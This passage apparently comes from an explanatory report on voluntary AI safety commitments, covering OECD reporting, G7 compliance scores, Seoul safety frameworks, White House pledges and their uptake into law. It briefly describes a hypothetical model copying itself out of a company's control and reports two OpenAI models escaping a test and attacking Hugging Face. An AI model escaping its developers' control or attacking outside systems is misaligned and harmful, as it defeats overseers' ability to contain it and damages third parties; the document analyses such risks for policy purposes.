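TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology services company, and Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy, answered the same questionnaire in 2025. TELUS Digital marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. The consultancy used its answers to explain how it advises clients. The answers show what kind of business each one is, but readers can't use them to compare how well the two manage risk, because neither was describing a frontier model of its own.

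Even the large developers are hard to compare. Bogen and colleagues found that some wrote at length about governance but were vague about practice, and others gave short answers with links to their own policies. Companies under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave the least detail.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sets out how much help with a biological weapon OpenAI and Anthropic each considered too much. OpenAI required strong safeguards before release if a model could give novices "meaningful" help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold was a model that could "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it.

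Both companies were worried about amateurs, but only OpenAI's wording gave a date for comparison. If the wording is read literally, a model that helped a student make a toxin but not spread it might cross OpenAI's line but not Anthropic's. Neither wording specifies how many extra successes in a test would count as "meaningful" or "significant", so an outsider with the test results could not be sure whether either company had kept its promise.

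### High marks for governments

The most favourable figures on whether G7 members keep their promises come from the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto. Its analysts give each member +1 for full compliance with a commitment, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failing to comply or doing the opposite. They average the scores and convert them to percentages, so that +1 becomes 100%, 0 becomes 50% and −1 becomes 0%. On a 2025 promise to keep investing in AI programmes for small firms, for instance, six members scored +1 and Japan and the United States scored 0, for an average of +0.75, or 88% (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*).

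Kirton gives an average of 92% for AI commitments since 2018, against 78% for all subjects since the G7 began. But the 92% covers just four commitments:

| Summit | What the G7 promised | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Promote retraining for new jobs | 75% |
| 2019 | Explore ways to share AI research and good practice | 100% |
| 2021 | Rally partners around the G7's approach to AI before a conference in Paris | 94% |
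| 2023 | Tell ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process | 100% |

The perfect score for 2023 therefore shows that governments started the discussion they had promised. The *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni, 2024) tested 20 other commitments from that summit, none of which concerned AI developers. The average score across 22 commitments on digital subjects is lower, at 74%, according to *G7 France*.

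Kirton infers that G7 governments do at home what their leaders promise together. That may be a fair conclusion about governments, but it doesn't establish what developers do. A government can score 100% for creating a working group even if every developer in the country ignores the code the group wrote.

### What became of the Seoul promises

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are easier to check. Sixteen companies made them in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

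By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes, but the other three companies on METR's list are not Chinese.

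The signatories did less well at writing down their most important promise, which was to stop. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight. By METR's count, only six companies, fewer than a third of the signatories, had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents on 65 criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, and often didn't make clear who had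 final authority.

Low scores are unsurprising in a young industry judged by the standards of much older ones, so it is more useful to compare the companies with each other. A company that combined the best practices already written down by any of the 12 on each point would score 54%, three times the median. Developers could therefore promise a good deal more without devising new practices.

These scores all measure what companies wrote. It often remains unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), which recommends having outsiders review this. Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews.

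Companies can also revise their commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions weakened them without a clear justification. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, concluded that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. The institute gave its highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic.

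Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, but between 2024 and 2026 all four gradually changed course and sought defence partners, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Whether this made the world less safe is debatable, but it shows that companies can abandon their own rules once breaking them becomes attractive.

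Competition explains much of why developers loosen their voluntary commitments. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the pressure to do so grows with the money at stake. Some safety frameworks already leave room for loosening because they measure risk relative to competitors. If several companies do this, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

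### No plan for a shared emergency

Even a company that followed its framework perfectly would have prepared mainly to prevent accidents. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers have put far less work into how they would respond together if prevention failed. One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself. Nobody would know exactly how dangerous it was, and the companies' policies contain no trigger or procedure for that case.

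The paper dates from March 2026. Four months later two OpenAI models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face.

The gap has an economic cause. A company that keeps staff on standby, or agrees to shut down a profitable service in an emergency, pays the whole cost, but everyone benefits. Uncertainty makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to pay into a common fund to avoid a climate disaster. Players who didn't know where the danger point was stopped contributing enough, even though they understood the stakes.

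His remedy is a registry run by a public authority. The authority would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for them. Each plan would specify what would trigger action, what the organization would do and what resources it had set aside. In a plan for an escaped model, OpenAI might state how quickly it would warn companies that host other people's models, and a hosting company might state when it would cut off traffic. The authority could then find gaps between the plans before an emergency. Companies might also put up money that they would lose if they failed to act.

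As with the Reporting Framework, a company could file a plan that it can't or won't carry out. Mengesha accepts this weakness and suggests regular exercises. An exercise is a better check than a questionnaire, because a company with nobody on call will have trouble hiding it.

### Scoring the White House pledges

The G7's code repeats much of what companies pledged to the Biden administration in 2023, so their record on those pledges is the nearest substitute for a test of the code. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

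The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators and Apple satisfied four. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the scores it describes for individual companies fit 17%.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned any points for sharing non-public information with the government.

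A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a pledge, though it may still have kept it. Most of the pledges didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons to keep quiet about how it guards its model weights. But some companies did describe their security in general terms. Anthropic mentioned a programme for detecting insider threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments with controlled access.

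High scores can also mislead. Watermarking and similar ways of tracing AI content averaged 92%, partly because companies that don't generate images or audio automatically got full marks. The eight companies that do generate them averaged 84%. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but companies also do this to advertise their products.

### Would they have done it anyway?

Nine developers that signed at Seoul compare as follows on the three sets of promises:

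| Developer | Reported to the OECD | Halting conditions in its framework, December 2025 | White House score, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 and 2026 | Development and deployment | 83% |
| Anthropic | 2025 and 2026 | Development and deployment | 80% |
| Google | 2025, probably 2026 | Development and deployment | 77% |
| Microsoft | 2025 and 2026 | Development and deployment | 73% |
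| Amazon | 2025 only | Deployment only | 67% |
| Meta | Never | Development and deployment | 67% |
| Cohere | 2026 only | Neither | 43% |
| xAI | Never | Deployment only | Made no pledge |
| Mistral | Never | No framework | Made no pledge |

The same four companies do best in every column. This result would be expected whether the commitments changed their behavior or these companies, which have large policy departments, would have acted this way anyway.

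Some of the evidence favours the second explanation. Several companies answered the OECD mainly with material they had already published. The first seven companies to make the White House pledges scored 69% on average, against 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect the pledges suited the first group's existing practices better.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know what companies did before making commitments and what similar companies did without making them. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, and only once. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what the commitment led them to change.

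The safety frameworks promised at Seoul are the best evidence that voluntary commitments change what developers do. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, before the summit, so the Seoul commitments did not prompt it. But METR's first survey, in August 2024, covered only three companies' policies, and the number had risen to 12 by the end of 2025. More than half of the 12 companies announced theirs in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to the report that Bengio chairs. Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft published thresholds for the first time, and their public promise at Seoul is a plausible reason.

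The EU was drafting its code of practice at the same time, and large developers knew they would soon need a framework, so the promise isn't the only plausible reason that companies wrote them. The eight companies without a proper framework faced no penalty for breaking the promise.

A stronger test would be a case where a developer's framework stopped a release the company badly wanted. OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns in September 2026 may be one, but it is unclear whether its framework required the decision or its managers would have made it anyway.

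The lack of proof also affects competition between developers. A developer willing to slow down if its rivals do needs to know that they have, and the rivals' unchecked answers to the OECD give it little reason to believe so.

### From promise to law

Defenders of voluntary commitments can reply that the commitments are most valuable later, when legislators copy them. Safety frameworks are the clearest example. Anthropic published one in 2023, 16 companies promised them at Seoul in 2024, and in 2025 both the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 required them from developers of the most powerful models. The content of the commitments carried over too. The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds for severe risk, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify models that could cause a catastrophe.

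The voluntary stage probably made those laws better. Legislators could see what a framework looked like and which parts companies could carry out. A company could hardly call a requirement impossible when a competitor had already met it. Voluntary commitments can also outlast binding rules. Nobody cancelled the companies' pledges to the White House when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order.

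Making a company's own framework legally binding, however, gives the company a reason to keep its promises vague. California can fine a large developer for breaking its published framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A framework full of phrases like "as appropriate" would be very hard to violate. The EU's code leaves less room for vagueness because its signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

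The Hiroshima code's path to law is much harder to trace. Japan built the Hiroshima principles into its guidelines for business in 2024, but those are voluntary too. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, and two months later the University of Tokyo researchers presented their findings at an event on aligning the Reporting Framework with that law. Some of the companies they interviewed hoped that one set of answers would eventually satisfy several countries' rules.

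The OECD currently warns that taking part does not count as compliance with any other framework, so a company that reports still has to do its legal paperwork separately. If G7 regulators accepted the OECD's questionnaire as part of that paperwork, Meta and Mistral would have a practical reason to fill it in, and a false answer could bring a legal penalty.
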